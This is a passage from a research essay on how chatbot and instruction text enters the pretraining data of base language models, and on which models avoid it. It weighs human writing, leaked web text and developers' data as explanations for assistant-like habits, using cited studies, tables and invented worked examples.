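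The people in these collections were not trying to find out whether the other speaker was human. Their messages were Reddit comments, requests to chatbots, bookings and practice dialogues for language learners. A model can match all of these and still have no good answer when a judge asks a nonsense question, such as how many eyes a blade of grass has.

Longer conversations also give a classifier more evidence. If it has an independent 75% chance of being right about each of five replies, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. But a human judge hasn't studied thousands of labelled examples, and a difference in average word length is hard to notice in five minutes. The classifier results therefore poorly predict how often a base model would pass as human with people.

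The base version of Llama-3.1-8B matched the Qwen base models on Reddit, with a MAUVE score of 0.97, but it scored 0.86 and 0.82 on the two sets of chatbot logs, where the Qwen models scored at least 0.95. This is possibly because the Qwen models saw more chatbot conversations during pretraining, perhaps including these public collections. If so, they imitate chatbot users well partly because they trained on the same kind of data that leads a base model to write like a chatbot.

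## How assistant text gets into base models, and which models avoid it

A base model's pretraining text may contain a lot of assistant writing. Some of it comes from the web, where people publish what chatbots write for them. Developers add much of the rest, usually to raise test scores or prepare the model for post-training. Their filters also change which human writing gets in.

### Chatbot writing on the web

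Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies most of the text for many base models. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* (2024), a report on a 15-trillion-token dataset drawn from this archive, tracks seven expressions that ChatGPT often uses, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency was roughly constant until a crawl in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. The rise shows when chatbot writing entered the archive. But people use most of these expressions too, so the counts don't measure how much of the text chatbots wrote.

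Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the amount by running AI-text detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 crawls. Detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text, so the raw share of flagged pages is misleading. Suppose a fraction p of pages contains AI text, and a detector catches a fraction s of those pages and wrongly flags a fraction w of the others. The share it flags is then

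f = ps + (1 − p)w, which gives p = (f − w)/(s − w)

In an invented example, if a detector flags 22% of pages, catches 80% of those with AI text and wrongly flags 4% of the rest, the true share of pages with AI text is (0.22 − 0.04)/(0.80 − 0.04), or about 24%. Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-alarm rate (w) mainly from crawls made before 2022, when almost every flagged page must have been a false alarm, and the detection rate (s) from texts whose origin they knew. They let both rates vary with the language of the page, and the false-alarm rate also with its length and type of site.

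| Pages in the August 2026 crawl | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|
| All pages | 24% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com sites | 29.5% |
| .edu sites | 6.1% |
| .gov sites | 5.8% |

The overall share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

A base model's training data should contain less AI text than these figures suggest. The figures include pages that a chatbot only edited, and developers usually combine crawls from many years. The web text for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, came from 104 crawls up to the end of 2024. Judging by the growth rate, only about 11% of pages contained AI text by then, and almost none did before 2022. Much of the AI text comes from the sites of small businesses and local organizations, where conversation is rare. Such text could teach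 a model a chatbot's polished phrasing without teaching it to introduce itself as an AI.

Developers who judge data by benchmarks have little reason to remove this text. Hugging Face trained small models on each crawl separately, and some of the latest crawls gave strong results. Hugging Face couldn't tell whether chatbot writing had helped, but saw no sign that it had done drastic harm.

### Instruction data added on purpose

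*Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes mixing "high-quality multi-task instruction data" into the pretraining of Alibaba's Qwen2 models to help them follow instructions better. Alibaba had done the same with earlier Qwen models. The report doesn't give the amount, so it could be a tiny or a substantial part of the 7 trillion pretraining tokens.

The developers used instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to write some of the next generation's pretraining data, according to *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 36-trillion-token dataset that includes trillions of tokens written by Qwen2.5 models, in formats including textbooks, questions and answers, and instructions. At least four of the seven base models in Kang and colleagues' comparison were Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 models, so a base model trained without assistant text might beat assistants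 by more than theirs did.

Other developers save instruction data for midtraining. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but it usually means a phase shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually complete account of one. The developers kept chats and other task data out of the first 5.9 trillion tokens, partly because such data has an outsized effect on test results. They then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens, made up as follows.

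| Midtraining data for Olmo 3 | Share |
|---|---|
| Web pages and scientific PDFs | 32% |
| Math and code written or rewritten by models | 29% |
| Questions and answers written by models | 14% |
| Code from GitHub | 10% |
| Step-by-step reasoning written by models | 8% |
| Flan, a set of test questions rephrased as instructions | 5% |
| Dialogues made for fine-tuning an earlier assistant, Tülu 3 | 1% |

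The Tülu 3 dialogues make up only about one token in 5,500 of the training data, but they total 1.1 billion tokens, nearly twice Šekrst's figure for an entire supervised fine-tuning stage. They also come late in training, and *Olmo 3* cites evidence that models memorize most strongly what they train on near the end. An Olmo 3 base model has therefore had something close to a round of assistant training, diluted with other text.

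The developers had good reason to include this material, because it improved benchmark scores even before any post-training. In a trial that held the total number of tokens constant, adding instruction data and written-out reasoning raised scores in every category, with the average rising from 48.8 to 50.7 and the math score from 43.1 to 48.7.

The developers also tried keeping the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends in a chat. The base model then produced those tokens in its answers, which broke the automatic scoring, and its score on a set of school math problems fell from 49 to 0. The developers replaced the tokens with blank lines, which removed an obvious sign of assistant training from the model's output but left the dialogues in the data. So a base model that never produces these tokens may still have trained on chats.

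Midtraining has since grown. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports that leading coding models such as GLM-5 and Composer 2 are midtrained on hundreds of billions of tokens, including agentic data, which records an AI system using tools to complete a task. Little of this data resembles a chat between friends, but it contains a lot of text written by an AI.

### Pages that models rewrite

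Developers can also have a model rewrite human text before they train on it. Suppose a forum post reads, "anyone else's sourdough come out flat?? third one this week, about to give up". An instruction-tuned model told to turn it into a question and answer might write, "Why does sourdough bread sometimes fail to rise? Common causes include an inactive starter and insufficient proofing time." The rewrite has more useful information about bread, but it leaves out the person's failed loaves and frustration.

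*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes synthetic data as a standard component of training. Producing it takes little computation, because a model with 1.8 billion parameters can rephrase web pages adequately, according to *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a dataset of filtered and rewritten pages. The Olmo 3 developers took 5 billion tokens of question-and-answer pairs from that dataset but rejected its four other kinds of synthetic text, which gave worse results than natural pages.

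They also had GPT-4o mini turn Reddit posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions, which made up another 5.9 billion tokens. This served their purposes by raising scores on knowledge tests. But it is one of the worst ways to use Reddit for training a model to imitate people in conversation, because it replaces real exchanges between people with quiz questions.

Even printed documents can pass through a model before they enter the training data. For Qwen3, one model transcribed PDF-like documents and another refined the transcriptions, which produced trillions of tokens. Some of that refinement only corrected scanning errors, but *Qwen3 Technical Report* doesn't describe how much the refinement changed the text.

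Google's Gemma 3 models learn from another model's probabilities rather than its text. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes pretraining by distillation, in which a student model learns to match the probability that a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. The penalty at each position becomes −Σ q ln p, where q is the teacher's probability for each token and p is the student's. The average penalty is smallest when the student matches the teacher rather than people. If the teacher has picked up an assistant's habits, the student can learn them even from a page that a person wrote.

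### Filters

Developers discard most of the text they collect from the web, and they increasingly use assistants to decide what to keep. Qwen2.5's developers used instruction-tuned Qwen2 models to score the training text for quality. Hugging Face used an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model to rate 500,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier to predict its ratings. Filtering FineWeb with this classifier removed 92% of the text. Gossip and small talk have little educational value, so a model trained on the remaining text would have few examples of casual conversation, even if people wrote all of it.

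A quality filter can also increase the share of chatbot writing in training data. The Olmo 3 developers trained theirs on examples of good text that included two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat. They then repeated the highest-scoring web pages up to seven times.

Suppose a collection has 1,000 pages, of which chatbots wrote 100. The filter drops the bottom 400, all by people, and keeps the next 550, including 80 by chatbots. The top 50, of which chatbots wrote 20, appear seven times each. The training text now has 900 pages, counting repeats, and 220 of them are by chatbots, so their share has risen from 10% to 24%. These numbers are invented, and *Olmo 3* doesn't report how much its filter favored chatbot text.

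Safety filters remove text rather than promote it. In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google describes filtering pretraining data to reduce the risk of "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and it did the same for Gemma 3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual material and sensitive personal details. Few reports give the amount removed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) does, in a study of keeping hazardous knowledge out of models, where the stricter filter removed 8.42% of pretraining documents.

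Such a filter can make a base model sound more like an assistant even though it adds no assistant text. Suppose 60% of people answer an insult with another insult and 40% stay polite. If a filter removes 90% of the rude exchanges, only 13% of the remaining replies are rude (6 out of 46). A judge who insults Owen would then usually get a polite answer, which is what judges expect from a chatbot. This may partly explain why abusiveness helped Pagan and colleagues' classifier tell people from models, though they didn't test this.

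### What "base" means on a model card

*Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, defines them as models that have only been through pretraining, and counts midtraining as part of pretraining. Developers use the term the same way. Under this definition, a model trained only on books from before 1931 and a model midtrained on chatbot dialogues are both base models.

Grading base models by what their training text contained is more useful for studying how people and models converse. The grades below go from least to most assistant text, and a model belongs in the last row that describes any of its data.

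| Grade | What the training text includes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-chatbot | Only text from before ChatGPT | Pythia, LLaMA 1, talkie-1930 |
| Modern web | Recent web pages, with any chatbot writing on them | talkie's modern twin |
| Model-written | Text that developers had models write or rewrite | Trinity-Large-TrueBase |
| Instruction | Instruction data or assistant dialogues added by developers | Qwen2, Olmo 3, Trinity-Large-Base |

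Only the pre-chatbot models qualify as clean. The grades don't measure the amount of assistant text, so a model trained on a handful of instructions ranks below one trained on trillions of rewritten tokens. They also leave out filtering and distillation, which a study would have to report separately.

Many models can't be graded confidently because their developers don't describe the training data in enough detail. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, is in the modern web grade at best, because Meta trained it partly on web pages from after ChatGPT's launch. Meta also used Llama 2 to help build the quality filters for Llama 3, according to a post that Hugging Face quotes.

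### The older candidates

Pythia is the easiest clean base model to check. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained it on the Pile, a public collection of text put together in 2020. Šekrst found no instance of "as an AI language model" in the Pile. But the largest Pythia model has only 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than a hundredth as many as Qwen3. If Pythia failed a Turing test, it could simply be because the model is weak.

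LLaMA 1, which Meta released in early 2023, is stronger. Its largest version has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Meta collected that data before ChatGPT appeared, but the model still sometimes writes refusals. It can use only 2,048 tokens of context, or about 1,500 words, which is enough for a five-minute chat but leaves little room for a long history of Owen's earlier messages.

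OpenAI's davinci-002 may also be free of assistant text, as its results in Milička and colleagues' comparison suggest, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this because the company hasn't published the model's training data. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists September 28, 2026, as the model's shutdown date. The original GPT-3, whose news articles readers couldn't tell from real ones, was due to shut down in January 2024, with davinci-002 as its replacement. Unlike Pythia, neither model can be downloaded, so once OpenAI closes access, outsiders can't repeat the earlier tests or run new ones.

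### Trinity-Large-TrueBase

The most promising recent candidate comes from Arcee AI, an American startup. In its 2026 announcement, *Trinity Large*, the company notes that most "base" releases have some instruction data "baked in". So it released two base checkpoints, copies of the same model saved at different points in training. Both have about 398 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token.

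| | TrueBase | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 10 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Learning rate lowered towards the end | No | Yes |
| Maximum context | 8,192 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 78.5% | 82.6% |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| Competition math (MATH500) | 48.2% | 65.2% |

Arcee AI's model card for *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* lists its instruction data as "None". That seems accurate for deliberately added instructions, but it doesn't mean the model avoided assistant text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the 20-trillion-token collection that the training text was drawn from. DatologyAI, which prepared the collection, used models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens for it. About 6.5 trillion of those were rewritten web pages, some turned into questions and answers and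 others given a more instructive tone.

Training had three phases, which used the same kinds of data, with more math and code later on. The 10-trillion-token point falls within the first phase. If all the rewritten pages went into the collection and were spread evenly, they made up about a third of it (6.5 of 20 trillion tokens), and TrueBase trained on more than 3 trillion tokens of them. The actual amount could be much higher or lower, because Sirovatka and colleagues don't report the share for each phase.

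That is thousands of times as much text as the Tülu 3 dialogues in Olmo 3, but a rewritten page about bread teaches a model much less about being an assistant than a dialogue with one does. TrueBase probably has less of an assistant's manner than Olmo 3, but it may well explain things the way a chatbot does.

The card for the later checkpoint, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, also lists "None" for instruction data. This is harder to defend, because after the main training the developers extended the model's context using 117 billion tokens that included Flan and other "instruction-style data". They included this data to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions, so they evidently thought it already had some. The card may cover only the 17 trillion tokens used before the extension, but the checkpoint was trained on the later data too. When choosing a base model, it is worth reading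 the technical report as well as the card.

TrueBase is also limited as evidence because a judge might catch it for odd remarks that the later checkpoint would have avoided. Developers lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, near the end of training so that a model can settle. Arcee AI saved TrueBase before doing this and warns of "raw or unstable behaviors". TrueBase has also had no midtraining on selected text, which Cao and colleagues suspected makes newer base models drift less. Comparing the two checkpoints would be informative, but they differ in training length, learning rate and data, so a gap between them wouldn't show which one was responsible.

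### A model from 1930

One way to keep chatbot text out of the training data is to use only text written well before computers existed. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained talkie-1930, a 13-billion-parameter base model, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose the cutoff because works from that period are out of copyright in the United States.

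Some later text got in anyway. Library records can give the wrong date, and an old book may have a modern introduction or footnotes. The developers filtered out such documents with a classifier that detects anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters generated text that named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks would spoil a test of whether the model can predict history, but they matter much less here. A footnote about the United Nations contains no assistant text, although a footnote written after 2022 conceivably could.

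Scanning errors are a bigger problem. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to transcribe every page, and one sample transcription from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* is barely readable. For the same amount of computation, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription is more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that it inserted modern facts. Transcription is therefore another way for a model's writing to enter human text, and developers of ordinary models have less reason to notice it.

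The base version of talkie is a poor choice for an ordinary Turing test. Its Owen would write like a newspaper or a letter from the 1920s and wouldn't know what an app is. Either would give him away within a message or two, even if base models are otherwise good at passing as human. The chat version has had more training in conversation, but Claude models took part in that training, so it isn't free of assistant influence.

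The model is more useful as a control. A base model may call itself an AI language model because it trained on text by chatbots, but a model trained on almost no text from after 1930 can't have learned the phrase that way. The developers also trained a twin on FineWeb, a dataset of modern web text. According to talkie-lm, the project's page on Hugging Face, the twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation. Nobody added instruction data to either model, so an assistant's habit that appeared only in the twin would have to come from the modern web.

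It wouldn't have to come from chatbots, though. The modern web also has customer service pages, help forums and science fiction about talking computers, and the twin was trained on cleaner text. The twin does better on standard tests, but leaving out questions that a person in 1930 couldn't have answered removes about half of its lead. A closer comparison would use two models trained on FineWeb, one on crawls from before ChatGPT and one on later crawls. Hugging Face trained 192 small models on separate crawls, but it compared their benchmark scores, not how they talked.

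### The models outsiders can't test

All these candidates are weaker than the leading companies' own base models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google appear to offer the public only post-trained versions of their best models, though Google does publish base versions of its smaller Gemma models.

OpenAI once offered the public its best base model, GPT-3, through its Completions API, a service that continues whatever text a customer sends. A transcript prompt like Ruth and Owen's needs this kind of service. In July 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* labelled the Completions API "legacy" and announced that there were no plans to release new models on it. Customers would instead use a service that accepts messages and returns an assistant's replies.

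Companies have commercial and safety reasons for not releasing their best base models, since a base model is hard to use and will continue harmful text as readily as any other. Outsiders must therefore choose between weak models that are free of assistant text, such as Pythia, and strong ones that have trained on it. If one of these models failed a Turing test, a stronger or cleaner one might still pass. Only the companies could run that test on their best base models, and none seems to have published one.

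## Why base models behave like assistants: three explanations tested

Most strong base models that outsiders can use were trained on some assistant text, but that doesn't prove the text made them behave like assistants. People also refuse requests, give advice and write lists, so a base model could have learned some of these behaviors from human writing.

### Three possible sources

One possible source of assistant-like behavior is chatbot text that leaked into the training data, such as conversations people post on the web. Even a tiny amount could matter, because a model's reply depends mostly on documents that resemble the prompt. Suppose a collection of a million dialogues includes 100 chatbot transcripts, and 80 of those transcripts label a speaker "Assistant", while only 20 dialogues between people do. Chatbots appear in 0.01% of all the dialogues but in 80% of those with that label.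 A well-trained model should therefore write like a chatbot four times out of five after "Assistant:", but almost never after "Owen:".

Instruction data that developers add could have a stronger effect, because it contains a much higher proportion of assistant text than the web does and often comes near the end of training. If this explanation is right, base models from different developers should behave differently even when their web data is similar.

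Human writing could also explain this behavior without any chatbot text. Clerks, librarians and advice columnists answered questions politely long before 2022, and often had to say they couldn't help. "Assistant" is an ordinary job title. By the mixture argument, a model given this label should produce text from a speaker who fits it, such as a helpful employee, and most helpful employees would refuse to assist with a crime. On this view, post-training only makes this character the default.

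### Refusals before and after ChatGPT

In a 2024 LessWrong post, researchers tested the common assumption that models learn to refuse only during post-training. They gave 100 harmful requests to three small base models and to the chat version of each. Each prompt presented the request as a user's message and ended where the assistant's reply would begin. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat versions refused 90%.

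Two of the base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, trained on web pages from before ChatGPT's release. It still refused about half the requests, but its refusals were often short and blunt. Vicuna, an assistant built from LLaMA 1, gave long moral explanations. The researchers caution that LLaMA 1 was also a weaker model, which sometimes just repeated the request, so the age of its training data may not fully explain its bluntness.

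In the discussion that followed, someone ran the same kind of test on the largest Pythia model. It refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the labels "User" and "Assistant", and 100% when an introduction described a chat between a curious user and a polite, helpful AI assistant. The rise is due entirely to that description. Pythia's training text is older than ChatGPT, so the model probably learned to predict how such an assistant would respond from human writing.

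The 100% is less impressive than it sounds. Pythia often wrote nonsense, and a number of its replies were what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", which say that the model doesn't understand or doesn't know how to do something. A count based on opening phrases treats these the same as refusals on principle.

Commenters disagreed about the cause. One suspected that companies had secretly given their base models some safety training before release. Another pointed to the instruction data in Qwen2 and the safety filter on Gemma 2's training text, which could leave refusals overrepresented. This commenter later dropped that as a general explanation because LLaMA 1 also refused, but still thought filtering and chatbot text might explain why newer base models refuse more eloquently. Others found the refusals unsurprising, since assistants in ordinary text also refuse harmful requests.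 One remarked that a model would probably expect a "henchman" to have fewer scruples than an assistant. One of the researchers guessed that "Sorry, I can't help with that" is simply very common on the internet.

Secret safety training can't explain why Pythia refuses, because Pythia's training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. Human writing is therefore the best explanation for why base models refuse at all when a prompt casts them as assistants. It doesn't explain the newer models' polished wording, for which leaked chatbot text, developers' data and filtering are all plausible causes. The exact refusal rates matter less, because the researchers used a different prompt format for each model and small changes to a prompt can greatly affect a base model's output.

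Developers can also change a base model's refusals deliberately. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding passages of reflection on safety to pretraining text. It reports that, before any fine-tuning, attempts to draw out harmful completions succeeded 9.89% of the time with an ordinary model and 2.92% of the time with one trained on the reflections. A variant of the method lowered the rate to 1.01%.

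Base models refuse some requests that many people would accept. *MLLMEraser* (2025) describes the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, an image and text model, declining to write a misleading review of a product it hadn't used. Fake reviews are common online, so this refusal is harder to attribute to human writing. It is only one example, but it comes from a family of models whose developers added instruction data to pretraining.

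### Counting "As an AI language model"

Hardly anyone would begin a sentence with "As an AI language model", so the phrase is a better marker of chatbot text than a refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", which a person might say. Šekrst counted the phrase in two pretraining collections, the Pile and the newer Dolma, which contains some chatbot transcripts, and in the data used to turn the OLMo 2 base model into an assistant. The last column gives an ordinary human phrase for comparison.

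| Text | "as an AI language model", per billion tokens | "I don't have time", per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0 | 226 |
| Dolma | 0.28 | 366 |
| Fine-tuning dialogues | 2,664 | 106 |
| Answers compared in preference optimisation | 4,907 | 165 |

Dolma contains the phrase 742 times in 2.6 trillion tokens. The fine-tuning dialogues are about 4,000 times smaller, at about 0.65 billion tokens, but contain it 1,737 times.

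Šekrst then had models continue prompts about consciousness, feelings and similar subjects. Some prompts were plain questions, and others were stories in which a chatbot was about to answer. A Pythia model with 410 million parameters referred to itself as an AI in 62 of 42,500 continuations, and Šekrst judged all 62 to be accidental. When asked whether it was conscious, it might write as someone discussing meditation or being interviewed by a reporter. The OLMo 2 base model, with 1 billion parameters, referred to itself as an AI in 1.8% of continuations, and in 31.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

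Across all the OLMo base checkpoints, 74% of the model's references to itself as an AI came from the prompt that told a story about a chatbot. When asked a plain question, the model referred to itself as an AI only 0.8% of the time. It had learned about talking machines and could write dialogue for them, but it didn't usually answer as one.

This surprised Šekrst, who had predicted that OLMo would pick up the chatbot's disclaimers from Dolma during pretraining. To check, Šekrst compared the probabilities of six possible next words after "As an AI language model, I don't have". At the end of the main pretraining run, the base model gave "access" a probability of 96% and "feelings" 0.1%, which reflects ordinary English, where "I don't have access" is far more common than "I don't have feelings". The probability of "feelings" had stayed below 2% except in the first moments of training. After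 supervised fine-tuning, "access" had a probability of 24% and "feelings" 25%.

The failed prediction is evidence that a little chatbot text on the web isn't enough to make a base model speak as an AI by default. The number of examples doesn't seem to be the reason. If Dolma is a fair guide to OLMo 2's training data, "as an AI language model" appeared about 1,100 times during the base model's 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, not far below the 1,737 examples in the fine-tuning data. But the fine-tuning examples are close together, appear in the assistant's own replies and come at the end of training. Midtraining on assistant dialogues shares these features to a lesser degree, so it should affect a base model more than the same dialogues scattered across the web.

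These models were very small, and a larger one might learn more from rare text. Dolma also only approximates OLMo 2's actual training data. Most importantly, Šekrst never gave the base model a transcript with the labels "User" and "Assistant". In the invented collection of dialogues, a small amount of leaked chatbot text matters because of the "Assistant" label. The experiment therefore can't rule out that leaked text shapes what a base model writes after "Assistant:".

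The prompt's format still mattered after post-training. The instruction-tuned models normally receive messages in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark each speaker's turn. When Šekrst gave them plain text instead, the fine-tuned model's references to itself as an AI fell from 31.1% to 7.1%, and the finished assistant's fell from 33.8% to 5.2%. Even with the template, when asked for a diary entry "as yourself", the finished assistant described a human day in 24 of 25 attempts, with activities such as jogging through a park.

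A base model playing Owen has no chat template or assistant label, so it should rarely say that it is an AI. The 0.8% rate for plain questions gives a very rough idea of the risk per answer. If Ruth asked ten questions about Owen's consciousness or feelings, and the risk was independent for each answer, the chance of the model saying it was an AI at least once would be about 8%. That chance should be lower if the transcript had already established Owen as a person, but it might be higher for a model trained on more assistant text.

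### Answering instead of continuing

A simple way to look for assistant training is to give a base model only a question and see whether it answers or just continues the text. Liu, Chen and colleagues tried this with 500 maths questions in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), using GPT-4o mini to sort the outputs into answers and continuations. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, a much larger model, answered least often, so the researchers called it "nearly pure". The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant.

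One of the Qwen models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, did worse with the usual kinds of help. It averaged 38.2% on five maths tests when given only the question, 23.8% with four worked examples, and zero with the introduction about a user and an assistant. Examples normally show a base model what to do, so this pattern suggests that the model had trained on questions followed directly by answers. Liu and colleagues suspect this because the model's developers used question-and-answer data from a chat model during pretraining.

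*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) offers the same explanation for a similar difference. Qwen2.5 base models could follow an instruction to put their final answer in a box, while Llama 3 base models followed it too inconsistently for the same training method to work. The explanation is a hypothesis in both cases, because Alibaba hasn't released the training data and the models also differ in other ways.

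A more direct test is to change the training data and see whether the habit changes. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) did this with Olmo 3 in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They had noticed that "Okay" opened 83% of the model-written reasoning in its midtraining data. When they started the base model's reply with "Okay" after a paragraph break, its accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 42% to 78%.

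They then went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated the midtraining on 10 billion tokens, replacing every "okay" with "chicken". When they started this model's replies with "Chicken", it got 37.2% of the problems right, compared with 2.4% for a model midtrained on the unedited text and given the same opening. No human writing could have taught the first model that "Chicken" introduces a careful solution, so a short round of midtraining is enough to give a base model a new habit.

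Removing "okay" from the midtraining data had a more limited effect. The probability that the model would choose the word after a paragraph break fell from 15% to about one in two million. But when the researchers supplied the word, it still led to careful reasoning, probably because the model had learned the connection before midtraining. Developers' data may likewise greatly change how often a base model starts other assistant habits, without removing abilities it learned from earlier text.

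A base model's reaction to a chat template is a less reliable test of what the model trained on. Researchers on LessWrong found that the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B handled its template without trouble, but the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish, according to *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026). Qwen3's developers used large amounts of model-written text, so the gibberish can't mean that the model had seen no assistant text. The model may never have learned the template's special tokens.

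### The helpful people already in a base model

Instruction data makes a base model more likely to answer, but ordinary text may already have taught it most of what it needs to do so. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 1,030 good answers with the instructions removed, so the training showed what answers look like but not which instruction each one belonged to. They then gave the models new instructions and had another language model compare their answers with those of a normally instruction-tuned version. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

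| Version of Llama 2 7B | Wins against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|
| Base model | 2.4% |
| Fine-tuned only on answers | 43.3% |
| Fine-tuned only to write poems from titles | 23.7% |
| Base model with three hand-written rules | 24.4% |

The hand-written rules gradually made the model more likely to end its reply, discouraged repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words. None of the rules described how to follow an instruction. The model trained on poems also wrote recipes and biographies when asked, though it had not been trained to write either.

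Hewitt and colleagues found part of the explanation in the base models' probabilities. Given an instruction, the Llama base model gave a higher probability to the right answer than to the answer for some other instruction 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. Subject matter alone could explain much of this result, because text about tiramisu is likely to follow a question about tiramisu. Still, the result means the base model already tends to connect an answer with its question, and only needs to become more likely to write answers at all.

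Llama 2's developers might have included instruction data without saying so, so the researchers repeated the experiment with an early OLMo model whose developers hadn't deliberately added any. Fine-tuning only on answers gave it a win rate of 43.7%, up from 4.7% for the base model. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports similar results, and adds that models can learn from sample answers alone which requests to refuse. The effect also appeared without any training when the answers were placed in the prompt.

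These results support the view that base models get some of their ability to follow instructions from human writing. They also make it more plausible that a small amount of developers' data could have a large effect. If three crude rules can turn a base model into a passable assistant, a billion tokens of real assistant dialogues should be enough to do the same.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant's character inside base models. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers had instruction-tuned models answer questions both normally and in hundreds of other roles, such as a ghost, a poet or a consultant. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the normal assistant. The difference, which they call the Assistant Axis, is a direction from other characters towards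 the assistant.

They then added this direction to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". The completions more often described supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and less often mentioned a religious or spiritual purpose. Completions of "I would describe myself as" more often used words such as "friendly" and "helpful". Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant comes mostly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training later adds other associations, such as being an AI.

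Their result fits the explanation based on human writing well, but the experiment has two weaknesses. An opening such as "My job is to" tends to lead to a human answer, so the models may have associated the direction with AI in ways this test couldn't show. Both models' training data also included text from after ChatGPT's release, which could have helped form the character. Repeating the experiment on Pythia or LLaMA 1 would deal with the second problem.

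A base model may have the traits that make up an assistant without having a consistent voice. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) reports that post-trained models can recognise their own writing but base models can't, which suggests that the assistant's distinctive voice comes mainly from post-training.

### How a model from 1930 learned to write listicles

The chat version of talkie shows how post-training can turn an old human habit into a chatbot habit. To give the assistant period manners, Levine and colleagues made its first training dialogues from old etiquette guides, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and fable collections. They then had talkie respond to newly generated prompts and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the responses. The training moved talkie towards the responses that Claude rated higher, and talkie's average score from Claude for following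 instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5.

After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version of talkie was "speaking in listicles". Its pretraining text was too old to include chatbot writing from the web, so it couldn't have learned the habit there. It also hadn't copied lists from Claude's answers, because Claude only chose among responses that the model had written itself. The model could already write lists, since cookbooks and manuals contain plenty of them. Claude's preferences, or something else in this stage of training, made lists its usual way of talking.

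Nobody applies such a judge directly to a base model, so the judge's preference for lists can't be the immediate reason that base models write them. But when developers use assistants to rewrite or filter web pages, the same preference could leave more lists in the training text, even if no chatbot identifies itself in that text.

### Which explanation fits which habit

The evidence suggests that the assistant-like habits of base models have more than one cause. Human writing explains the habits that appear in older models, and developers' data is the best explanation for some of the clearest differences between newer models.

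| Habit | Most likely source | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusals, or claims not to know how | Human writing | LLaMA 1 and Pythia also refuse |
| Long, polished refusals | Chatbot text, but by an unknown route | Common in newer base models, unlike LLaMA 1 |
| "As an AI language model" | Chatbot text, probably in developers' data | Absent from the Pile and very rare in Dolma |
| Answering every bare question | Developers' data | Qwen2.5 does it, but DeepSeek-V3-Base doesn't |
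| A friendly, helpful character | Human writing | The Assistant Axis leads to therapists and consultants |
| Lists where a sentence would do | Unclear | talkie learned them from a judge's choices |

I am most confident in the first row, because two models from before ChatGPT show the habit, and least confident in the third. A disclaimer must originally come from a chatbot, but it could reach a base model through the web or through its developers. Šekrst's results support the developer route only if they also hold for larger models and for prompts with an "Assistant" label.

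Any of these habits would give a base model away in a Turing test only if it appeared while the model was playing someone like Owen, and none of these experiments measured how often that happens.

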